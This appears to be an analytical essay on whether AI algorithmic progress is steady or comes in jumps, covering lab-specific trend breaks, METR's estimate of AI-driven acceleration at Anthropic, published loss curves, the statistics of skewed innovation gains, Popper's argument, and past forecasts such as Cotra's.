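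The slope of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models depends heavily on GPT-4. It came out in March 2023, almost a year before the next model in the series, and scored almost as high. A line through the nine later models rises by about 11 points a year, much closer to the 14 for reasoning models. Either GPT-4 was unusually good for its date, or non-reasoning models had also begun to improve faster by early 2024.

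An earlier analysis by Epoch AI also found a break before reasoning models appeared, estimating that the index's growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before o1. It dated the break in METR's time horizons to October 2024, with an estimated speedup of only 40%. With so few models, an estimated date could easily be off by several months. But if the April date is right, reasoning models can't have started the acceleration.

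METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *47* (2026), METR's David Rein, who helped develop the measure, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew by about 3.3× a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about a later update, METR had already suggested a faster doubling time of three to five months from 2024, but based on only six models. With more models, the doubling time since 2024 was about 3.5 months, or 10× a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is twice the original rate, compared with 1.4 times in Epoch AI's earlier estimate.

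### One break at each laboratory

The record for the whole industry can hide differences between companies. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the companies' records in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. On this account, the 2024 speedup was in OpenAI's models, which then held the industry record for a while. Anthropic's models show no speedup in 2024, but they began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the industry did not speed up twice and reach four times its original pace.

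Epoch AI's scores show roughly this pattern. The rates below come from the first and last model in each period.

| Company | First model | Last model | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 13 |
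| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 22 |

OpenAI's break looks much larger here than the twofold change nostalgebraist describes, partly because the company's scores barely rose in the year after GPT-4. Individual scores are also uncertain by about two points or more in either direction, which matters over periods this short.

nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break shouldn't simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving there a year later. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, well before the break. It scored 7.5 points more than the company's best model of four months earlier, but the next seven months added only 5 points. For nostalgebraist's explanation to work, Anthropic must have introduced the method in early 2025 and expanded it substantially only later.

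METR has a different explanation, that AI systems have sped up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks in which a small team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4.

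METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably had a larger role in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

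AI assistance would have to be very effective to double the rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how effective. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. Let *g* be the yearly growth in log effective compute from better algorithms and *h* the growth from more training compute. If total progress doubles while *h* stays the same, growth from algorithms has to rise to

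$$2(g + h) - h = 2g + h$$

This is 2 + *h*/*g* times the old rate, or between 2.5 and 3 times if *h* is between half of *g* and all of it. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speedup comes from AI. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and only labour has sped up, labour must become four to nine times as productive for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10×, since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speedup of about 12×, but people are often poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

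The published scores also fit a jump combined with a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used an AI coding tool to refit METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview, the first of a new family of larger Anthropic models. With the jump included, the slope needed to rise only by a factor of 1.63. dprkay thinks METR may be right that progress is now about twice as fast, but suspects that the speedup for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5 times. Growth in the number of researchers or noise could also explain the apparent speedup. One Anthropic researcher whom METR quotes preferred an explanation other than AI, but that explanation is redacted in the report.

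Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI partly tests whether coding agents caused Anthropic's break. OpenAI's researchers also had coding agents by late 2025, so if these tools caused the break, OpenAI should have sped up again at around the same time. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's models improved by 11.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and by 16.5 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. That looks like a second speedup, but starting from o1-mini instead of o1 raises the earlier rate to 14.8 and removes most of the difference. Public scores up to mid-2026 therefore can't settle the dispute, though METR's unpublished evidence or later models might.

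### The laboratories' loss curves

Until late 2026, outsiders could study pre-training at the leading companies only through finished models. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards in the post *Perplexity and intelligence*. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied with his company's loss curve in December.

OpenAI's curve is far from smooth. It plots the log-perplexity of 13 models on text from OpenAI's own codebase that was kept out of training. Cotra and Denain, with Cunningham, fitted two lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and 0.156 per year after it.

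The curve has no comparable break in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pre-training loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which pre-training loss does not measure.

Kaplan makes the same point with specific models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, lists the models' losses alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

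| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on the index but have almost the same loss. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, while their scores rise from 130 to 133 and then 140. An analyst with only the loss curves would have missed the introduction of reasoning training, the biggest change in AI training in those years.

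Anthropic's curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. It is also flat across the three Sonnet models. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 notes in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) a large drop in loss for the November model, which also scored much higher on the index than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Each company calculates loss with text from its own codebase, so oaoage warns that only the slopes are comparable.

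The drop in OpenAI's loss in 2026 may have come from many ordinary improvements applied together, followed by larger training runs, rather than from a new invention. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the break marks when OpenAI put its discoveries to use, not when it made them. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks it is the explanation that others should have to beat.

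The shape of the curve also depends on which models it includes. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, from February 2025. So part of the fall in loss after the break only returned to a level OpenAI had already reached with a larger model. Mowshowitz also reports a worry that the curve doesn't correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits it had little text to test on.

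Even if the curve is accurate, a fall in loss is hard to convert into an efficiency gain. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki himself raised. One is that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach. Suppose the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.85. If the floor is 0.80, the avoidable part of the loss has halved. With a scaling exponent of 0.09, close to the one that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers, halving it under the old method would take about 2,200 times as much compute. If the floor is 0.30, the avoidable part has shrunk by only a twelfth, which would take about 2.6 times as much compute. Without knowing the floor, or how much compute each model used, outsiders can't tell how much faster OpenAI's algorithms improved in 2026.

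## How separate jumps can add up to a steady rate

Separate inventions can produce a fairly straight trend in at least three ways. Gains of different sizes can average out over the years. Growing compute can keep raising the value of an existing invention. Laboratories can also adopt and refine an invention at different times, which spreads one jump over several years. All of these may happen at once, but a forecaster who extends the trend relies on a different assumption in each case.

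### Gains that arrive at random

Suppose inventions arrive at random, with a fixed average number a year but no schedule. Log gains add, so the total log gain after *T* years is the sum of however many happened to arrive. If inventions with a log gain of *g* arrive λ times a year on average, independently of one another, then

$$\text{mean} = T\sum_i \lambda_i g_i, \qquad \text{variance} = T\sum_i \lambda_i g_i^2$$

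where the sums run over the different sizes of invention. The mean grows in proportion to *T*, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) grows only with the square root of *T*. The yearly average therefore becomes steadier as the record gets longer. Forecasters who expect separate improvements to average out are relying on this.

The example in the table uses the jump sizes that Dario Amodei mentioned, but the arrival rates are invented, chosen so that the mean matches his guess of about 4× a year.

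| Size of gain | Arrivals per year (invented) | Log gain of each | Share of the mean | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 3 | 0.08 | 39% | 7% |
| 2× | 0.55 | 0.30 | 27% | 19% |
| 10× | 0.2 | 1.00 | 33% | 74% |

The mean yearly gain is 0.60 in base-10 logs, which is a factor of 4.0, and the standard deviation is 0.52. The range within one standard deviation of the mean is 1.2× to 13× for a single year, but 2.7× to 5.8× for the yearly average over a decade. The tenfold gains account for a third of the mean but three-quarters of the variance, because each gain adds to the variance in proportion to the square of its log.

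Few individual years are close to the average. About 82% of years contain no tenfold gain, and those years average only 2.5×. Nearly two-thirds of all years are below 4×. A forecaster with five years of data has a 37% chance of having seen no tenfold gain. A forecaster who had seen none would probably estimate the rate at around 2.5× a year and think it quite stable.

If the same mean came entirely from gains of 1.2×, about 7.6 of them would arrive each year. The range within one standard deviation would then be 2.4× to 6.6× for a single year, and 3.4× to 4.7× for the average over a decade. So separate gains average out to a steady rate much better when most of the progress comes from small ones.

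The total gain can also remain very uncertain even as the average becomes steadier. In the example with tenfold gains, the range within one standard deviation for the total gain over a decade is about 25,000× to 47 million×. The expected wait for a 1,000-fold gain is about five years, give or take two. Forecasters are still more uncertain about the rate itself. An 80% interval for the decade's yearly average would be about 2.5× to 6.5× in this example, while Anson Ho's 80% interval for the actual rate is 2× to 50×.

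The calculation also assumes that the arrival rates stay fixed. They could rise as companies hire more researchers or fall as the easy ideas run out. An average of past progress can't predict either change.

### When a few inventions dominate

The example has only three sizes of gain, and the largest is 10×. Averaging works less well if gains have no obvious upper limit. Economists have found a pattern close to this in the financial value of innovations. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (2000), Scherer and Harhoff report that the most valuable tenth of each sample captured between 48% and 93% of total returns. They conclude that even a very large portfolio of projects still carries substantial risk.

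The underlying data appear in a companion paper by Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*. It covers patents, university royalties, start-up companies and new drugs. For each sample, the researchers fitted the curve

$$N = kV^{-a}$$

where *N* is the number of innovations worth at least *V*. If *a* is 1 or less and the curve continues indefinitely, the distribution has no finite mean. The average of a growing sample never settles, because sooner or later an innovation turns up that outweighs everything before it. Among the most valuable innovations in each sample, *a* was below 1 in ten of twelve cases, and only the two drug samples were above it. For university royalties in most years it was about 0.65. At that value, ten times as many inventions would typically be worth about 35 times as much in total.

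One of the samples shows how much a few large gains can affect an average. The researchers imagined putting $1,000 into each of 110 technology companies that first sold shares to the public between 1983 and 1986. By the end of 1995 the investments were worth $534,580, and three companies (Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen) accounted for 39% of that. The researchers then noticed that their search had missed Microsoft, where another $1,000 would have grown to $129,958 and raised the total by almost a quarter.

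Scherer and colleagues found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, usually fitted better than the power law. A log-normal distribution has a finite mean, so averages eventually settle, but this can take a very long time. If a log-normal curve exactly described the 772 German patents in the study, with 88% of the value in the top tenth, the average value of 772 such patents would have a standard error of about 73% of the true mean. For the least skewed sample, 66 drugs from the early 1980s, the standard error would be about 23%.

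It isn't obvious what this implies for AI, because compute-equivalent gains multiply while sums of money add. Suppose the gains themselves follow a power law, so that the chance of a gain *G* larger than *x* is

$$P(G > x) = x^{-a}$$

Then the chance of a natural log gain larger than *y* is

$$P(\ln G > y) = e^{-ay}$$

This falls off quickly, so the average log gain converges even when *a* is below 1. Occasional gains of 1,000× would be compatible with a fairly steady long-run rate. The average would fail to converge only if the log gains were as skewed as the money values were.

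There are too few large AI inventions to fit a curve to them. In the nanoGPT speedrun, the largest tenth of the steps supplied slightly under half of the total log gain, about as concentrated as the drug sample. That concentration is fairly mild, but the contest's rules exclude most ways to make a large gain. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the log gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. An invention that large leaves no others of similar size to average it with, so a forecaster who extended the rate into the future would be assuming that another Transformer is due. Even the Transformer's log gain did not arrive all at once, since by the same extrapolation about a quarter of it came after 2017, as training runs grew.

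### One invention and growing compute

The Transformer's gain grows with scale, so it can keep producing measured progress long after its invention. Let the avoidable part of the loss fall with compute *C* as

$$L_{\text{old}} = A\,C^{-a}, \qquad L_{\text{new}} = B\,C^{-b}, \qquad b > a$$

Suppose the old method uses compute *C* and the new method needs only *C*/*f* to reach the same loss, so that *f* is the gain. Setting the two losses equal gives

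$$A\,C^{-a} = B\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-b} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}$$

In this formula *C* is the compute that the old method would need, which nobody actually spends. Forecasters usually know the compute of the new models instead. Written in terms of that, the same gain is

$$f \propto C_{\text{new}}^{\,b/a-1}$$

If the compute of new models grows by a constant factor each year, so does *f*. The measured log gain then rises in a straight line, even though nobody has invented anything since the new method appeared.

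Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, which makes *b*/*a* − 1 about 0.39. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1× a year, so the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow by 73% a year (4.1^0.39 ≈ 1.73). With the exponent for a Transformer without the later refinements, 0.089, it would grow by 59% a year. Their own extrapolation, 63% a year, is between the two.

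| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in the gain over LSTMs | Yearly growth in the gain over Transformers of the same design |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 73% | 0% |
| 2× | 31% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

A forecaster who treats compute and algorithms as separate trends can therefore make a large error when compute growth changes. If it slows from 4.1× to 2× a year, holding the algorithmic rate at 73% gives effective compute growth of about 3.5× a year, but the exponents imply only 2.6×. After five years, the forecast is too high by a factor of four.

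The rate also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at about 2×, so that growth rate is zero. Growth of 63% a year would compound to more than 130× over a decade, but a developer who already uses these models would gain nothing from it.

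The zero comes from treating the benefit of mixture-of-experts as a fixed 2×, which may be wrong. Forethought cites two later studies that estimate it at 7× for 10²² FLOP and 20× for 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the benefit grows with compute. If it does, progress against dense Transformers would also be above zero while compute grows. It would be zero only against models that already had the same mixture-of-experts design.

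Chinchilla scaling is a stronger example. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting the 2020 rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 18 at a loss that takes 10²⁴ FLOP under the old rule, and by about 46 at a loss that takes 10²⁵. Under the corrected rule, reaching the second loss takes only 3.8 times as much compute as reaching the first, which is less than a year's growth in training compute. Anyone still measuring against the 2020 rule would record more than a 2.5× improvement in that year from a correction published in 2022.

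Holding compute fixed removes this effect. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought found that efficiency improved by 21,400× from 2017 to 2025 when compute grew as it did historically, but only 155× when compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time was about 7 months with growing compute and about 13 with fixed compute, and the Transformer still accounted for nearly all of the smaller gain. In the current version, progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have been only about 20× over the whole period, less than the gain from better hardware.

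Compute can also produce a steady rate through research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a standard economic model in which the algorithmic multiplier *A* depends on the compute *E* that researchers have for experiments:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\gamma}$$

Here γ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better. *A* settles into steady growth when these two effects balance, which happens when

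$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{\gamma}{\beta} \times \text{growth rate of } E$$

In this model, unlike in the LSTM comparison, researchers keep finding new methods, but the rate of progress still comes from growth in compute. Halving the growth rate of experimental compute eventually halves the growth rate of *A*. If experimental compute stopped growing, progress would continue but slow down each year. By contrast, a gain that comes only from running an old invention at a larger scale would stop growing as soon as training runs stopped getting larger.

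The model assumes that compute limits all algorithmic progress. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr, one of the model's developers, grants that this may be true of only part of the progress. He also notes that AI systems could add enough research labour to outweigh a slowdown in compute.

Growing compute may also change which inventions researchers can find. Forethought describes pools of methods that open up when training runs become large enough for the methods to help. This makes extrapolation less reliable, since progress could be slower or faster than past rates would predict. With compute held fixed, researchers might soon exhaust their current pool. But a pool that opens at some future scale might be much richer than any before it, and past rates provide little evidence about what it contains.

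### Adoption at different times

Progress across the industry can also look smoother than the discoveries behind it because laboratories adopt new methods at different times. Suppose five laboratories are equally efficient until one finds a method that makes it 10× more efficient, and one more laboratory adopts the method each year. The average base-10 logarithm of their efficiency rises by 0.2 a year, so an analyst who pools their models will find steady progress of about 1.6× a year for five years, even though each laboratory improved in a single jump.

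Pooling does not smooth the record for the best model in the same way, because that record jumps tenfold in the first year. But the record can look smoother when different laboratories take the lead. Suppose one laboratory makes a 16-fold gain every 32 months, and a rival makes gains of the same size halfway between those of the first. If the two are close enough to keep overtaking each other, the record rises fourfold every 16 months. The average rate is the same as for one laboratory alone, but each step is half as large on a logarithmic scale.

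Real laboratories do seem to adopt methods at very different times. The comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* found that Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model, was about ten times as efficient as two open model families from 2023. It adds that Gopher still followed the 2020 scaling rule, which one of the two later families had abandoned. The developers of the open models evidently still lacked something in DeepMind's recipe two years later.

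A steady rate that comes from adoption is weak evidence of how fast researchers are making discoveries now. A laboratory that needs 61 times as much compute as the leader, the largest gap in the study of developers' "secret sauce", could improve by 2.7× a year for about four years just by catching up. An average across laboratories could therefore keep rising at its usual pace for some time after discovery had slowed. A laboratory that is behind can also improve much faster than researchers make new discoveries, since it can adopt several years of inventions at once. This may partly explain why MIRI's estimate of 16–60× a year is so much higher than most others.

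Late adoption can also make a trend look less steady. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic sped up in 2025 because it adopted a method that OpenAI had been using for a year. According to gw, OpenAI's models in 2026 came from two years of ordinary research that the company had saved up and then released within a few months. A single laboratory's record can therefore be more uneven than its research, while the pooled record across laboratories is smoother.

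Refinement after an invention also spreads out its benefits. If a method were worth 2× when it first appeared and 10× four years later, its users would see progress of 1.5× a year in between. Gundlach and colleagues found little such refinement of the Transformer in small models, where the post-2017 changes they tested improved it by less than 3× in total. Refinement may matter more in large models, and Josephson reports that the biggest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Reasoning training is a better example, since much of its benefit came as OpenAI expanded it after o1.

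### Whether progress is punctuated

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress was "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest", with rare changes of architecture separating long periods of small refinements. They think future progress may also depend on finding new architectures and could slow substantially if compute stops growing.

The first part of this holds up fairly well for the years before 2023. In their reconstruction, which leaves out better training text, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of the log gain. The total gain is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated. Even if the whole difference came from small, gradual improvements, the two large changes would still account for 72% of the log gain.

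But how much progress seems to come in jumps also depends on where the record starts. Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and found that better data contributed more than all the changes to models. Analysts who compare today's models with those of 2019 will mostly see many small gains, at least in small training runs, while those who start from an LSTM will mostly see one invention, the Transformer. Neither comparison is wrong, but only the later starting point resembles the position of a developer predicting next year's progress.

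In his reply of November 2026, Davidson accepts that scale-dependent methods inflate estimates of algorithmic progress. He is considering a software intelligence explosion, during which training compute would barely grow, so a rate that depended on growing compute would overstate how fast progress could be. But he thinks the error is small, because companies probably compare each new model with their own methods from a few months or a year earlier rather than with an LSTM.

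He shows how to correct for the remaining error with an invented example, in which a company measures a gain of 3.3× between its 2025 and 2026 methods. To remove the effect of extra compute, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only the 10²⁵ FLOP it used in 2025. The older methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5×. The first calculation overstated the gain by a third.

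The exponents for the LSTM and the Transformer give a more demanding test, since few methods can depend on scale as strongly as the Transformer apparently does. If a company adopts such a method and measures its gain three months later, compute growth in the meantime inflates the result by 15%. The result is inflated by 73% after a year, and 27-fold after six years with the same reference algorithm. Frequent measurement also counts the gain only once, because the next reference algorithm already includes the new method. A company that had measured this way since 2017 would have credited the Transformer with a gain of about 77× and attributed its later growth in value to larger training runs.

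Davidson's argument works if companies measure progress as he supposes, but he presents that as a guess. His argument also doesn't apply to public estimates that fit one rate to a decade or more of models, such as Ho and colleagues' figure for 2012 to 2023. Frequent measurement corrects only the size of each gain. If researchers need ever larger training runs to notice that a method works, they would find fewer such methods with compute held fixed, however carefully they measured the ones they found.

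The laboratories' recent disclosures help only a little. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Growing compute is therefore less likely to explain most of Anthropic's progress, though here too the split between algorithms and compute depends on the reference algorithm. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, calls the pace of improvement in pre-training key to understanding advances in AI. But both companies published charts of loss over time, which combine the effects of better methods and larger training runs.

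Davidson asks companies to publish the comparisons at constant compute. A series of them would also help to settle whether progress comes in occasional large jumps, because measuring against recent methods removes both the inflation and the smoothing effect of growing compute. If a company found gains of about 4× every year, that would be good evidence that many separate improvements were averaging out. If it found 1.5× in most years and 20× in one, a steady rate would describe its research poorly, even if its models' capabilities had risen in a straight line.

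## Whether breakthroughs can be forecast

A forecaster might try to predict which idea comes next, when somebody finds it, how much it improves AI, or how much all new ideas together improve AI over some period. The yearly efficiency rate is a forecast of only the last of these. Critics of the rate say that nobody can forecast the next breakthrough, but a forecaster could fail completely at predicting ideas and dates and still get the total improvement about right.

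### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can know future discoveries in advance. He was attacking theories, such as Marx's, that claim to predict the course of history scientifically. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) sets out Popper's summary of this argument in five steps.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
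2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, there can't be a theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore, the attempt to build one is misguided.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's informal reason for it, that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 2010 had described the Transformer in full, with its queries, keys and values, it would have been part of what was known in 2010, not a future discovery. In 1982 Popper also published a formal proof that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

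Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the informal reason is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows it now, but people can still correctly predict what others will come to accept. The article also mentions a milder objection, that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build it.

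The television example helps show which AI forecasts Popper's argument rules out. People may foresee the outline of an idea, but nobody can give its full details before someone has it, so nobody can use those details to work out its date or effect in advance. A forecaster can still estimate how often ideas of a certain kind have arrived and how much they have helped.

Forecasting total progress doesn't require knowing which ideas will produce it. In 1975 Gordon Moore could not have described the hafnium insulators or upright fins that later kept transistor density rising, but his forecast that it would double every two years held up well for decades. Popper himself allowed for predictions that certain developments will happen under certain conditions.

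McDonough illustrates Popper's argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would lead to mass starvation and could not have known how farming would improve. But Malthus went wrong because he expected too little from all future improvements together, and he didn't need to foresee any particular fertiliser or machine to avoid that mistake.

Popper's distinction between laws and trends is a better objection to the yearly rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought no prediction could rest on a trend alone, because a trend can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. A forecast that efficiency will improve 3× a year for as long as training compute grows 4× a year is a conditional prediction, the kind Popper considered typical of science, but without that condition it is what he called a prophecy.

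### What people predicted before each invention

No well-known forecast from before 2017 describes the Transformer. Vaswani and colleagues credit their co-author Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrence with self-attention and starting the work to test it. This fits Popper's argument that predicting a new idea requires already having it. Their paper was about translation, and although it mentioned plans to try the method on images, audio and video, it didn't predict how useful the method would be at larger scales.

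In their 2017 paper on human feedback, Christiano and colleagues wrote that in the long run they wanted learning from preferences to be no harder than learning from a programmed reward. They gave no date for this aim and did not estimate its benefit. Even in November 2022, OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and its staff later said the chatbot's popularity had surprised them.

Some predictions of reasoning models were much more specific. When Noam Brown joined OpenAI in July 2023, he said he would try to generalise the methods that let game-playing programs compute for longer before each move. If this worked, he wrote, language models might one day be 1,000 times better than GPT-4, though each answer might also cost 1,000 times as much. He was right about the approach and the higher cost, but he gave no date, and he later helped develop o1.

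In June 2024, three months before o1, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to correct their errors, make plans and search for solutions, which would let them make good use of much longer thinking. This is close to what happened. But he had worked at OpenAI until that spring, and journalists had been reporting on a secret reasoning project there since November 2023. STaR and other parts of the method were also already public. He was predicting that a known line of research would succeed, which is easier than predicting a discovery.

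### The 2021 debate and the Olympiad bet

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, and Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 work on human feedback, debated how suddenly AI would improve. Christiano expected large jumps mainly in areas that had received little investment. He thought low investment explained much of the apparent leap by AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016. Yudkowsky expected trends to break more often, perhaps including a single discovery with a much larger effect than the Transformer had.

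They had trouble finding a bet that would settle the matter. Rohin Shah, another participant, pointed out that they seemed to agree on nearly everything up to the great discovery, so there was little to bet on before then. Yudkowsky said his view made sharp kinks much more likely in loss curves for programming or for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. When reasoning models arrived three years later, scores jumped most in programming and competition mathematics. But pre-training loss, the measure plotted in most loss curves, hardly changed between GPT-4o and o1.

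Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question with a clear answer: whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from February 2022, gives Christiano's probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI reasoning model reached gold-medal level without tools and under the same time limits as the human contestants, as Willison reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*.

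Yudkowsky had therefore given what happened about twice the probability that Christiano had. In information theory, that is worth one bit of evidence:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1, \qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13$$

The second figure is what Christiano would have gained if no AI had won gold. One bit is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's general view, and even he hadn't said gold was more likely than not. The bet was about whether an AI would win gold by a deadline, and neither probability depended on which method would succeed. Someone could similarly have predicted television without knowing how to build one.

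A commenter on the debate objected to how Christiano's side used trend lines. The rating of Go programs may have stayed on trend, but the search methods behind the earlier part of it had stalled, and even in 2021 they couldn't match human champions on their own. The trend continued because somebody found a new method. On this view, anyone who extends a trend is also predicting, without giving a reason, that somebody will find the next method in time.

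### Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress

The best-documented mistake about algorithmic progress is in a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, partly by comparing the compute it might need with the computation human brains do. The report distinguished gradual improvements from a "breakthrough" that would make an impossibly large training run feasible.

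For the gradual part, Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet on image recognition fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress towards transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise a kind of model that nobody has trained, and because such a model might require advances on several separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. Depending on the version of the calculation, the required compute would halve every two to three and a half years, and could fall 100-fold to 100,000-fold in total by 2100.

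Scott Alexander compares these assumptions with later estimates in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a 2025 review by John Crox.

| Growth per year | Cotra, 2020 | Epoch AI's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Physical training compute | About 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

On a logarithmic scale, the algorithmic estimate accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall. Alexander puts the distance to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude. That would take about 22 years at a constant 3.6× a year and about 12 at 10.7×. Correcting only the algorithmic rate would bring the 22 years down to 13. The full model doesn't keep growth constant, so it gives different dates, but the effect is similar. When Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, the estimate for human-level AI moved from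 2043 to 2030.

Alexander blames the choice of test. Matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019, and estimates of algorithmic progress vary greatly with the difficulty of the target, as Erdil and Besiroglu also found. That can explain only part of the error, because Hernandez and Brown's rate was already 1.7× a year before Cotra lowered it. The 3.0× a year is also an estimate, close to the rate Ho and colleagues got by assuming smooth progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of this progress comes from using old inventions at larger scales, Cotra may have been less wrong about new methods than the table suggests.

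Yudkowsky had criticised the report for a different reason. He expected people to find a new paradigm, whose benefit couldn't be expressed as a multiple of compute, before the 2050s, the report's central forecast for transformative AI. Alexander thinks no such shift had happened by early 2026, and that reasoning models weren't a big enough change to count. So Yudkowsky seems to have been right that AI would come sooner, but so far not about why. Cotra's largest error was underestimating the ordinary rate of progress rather than missing a single breakthrough.

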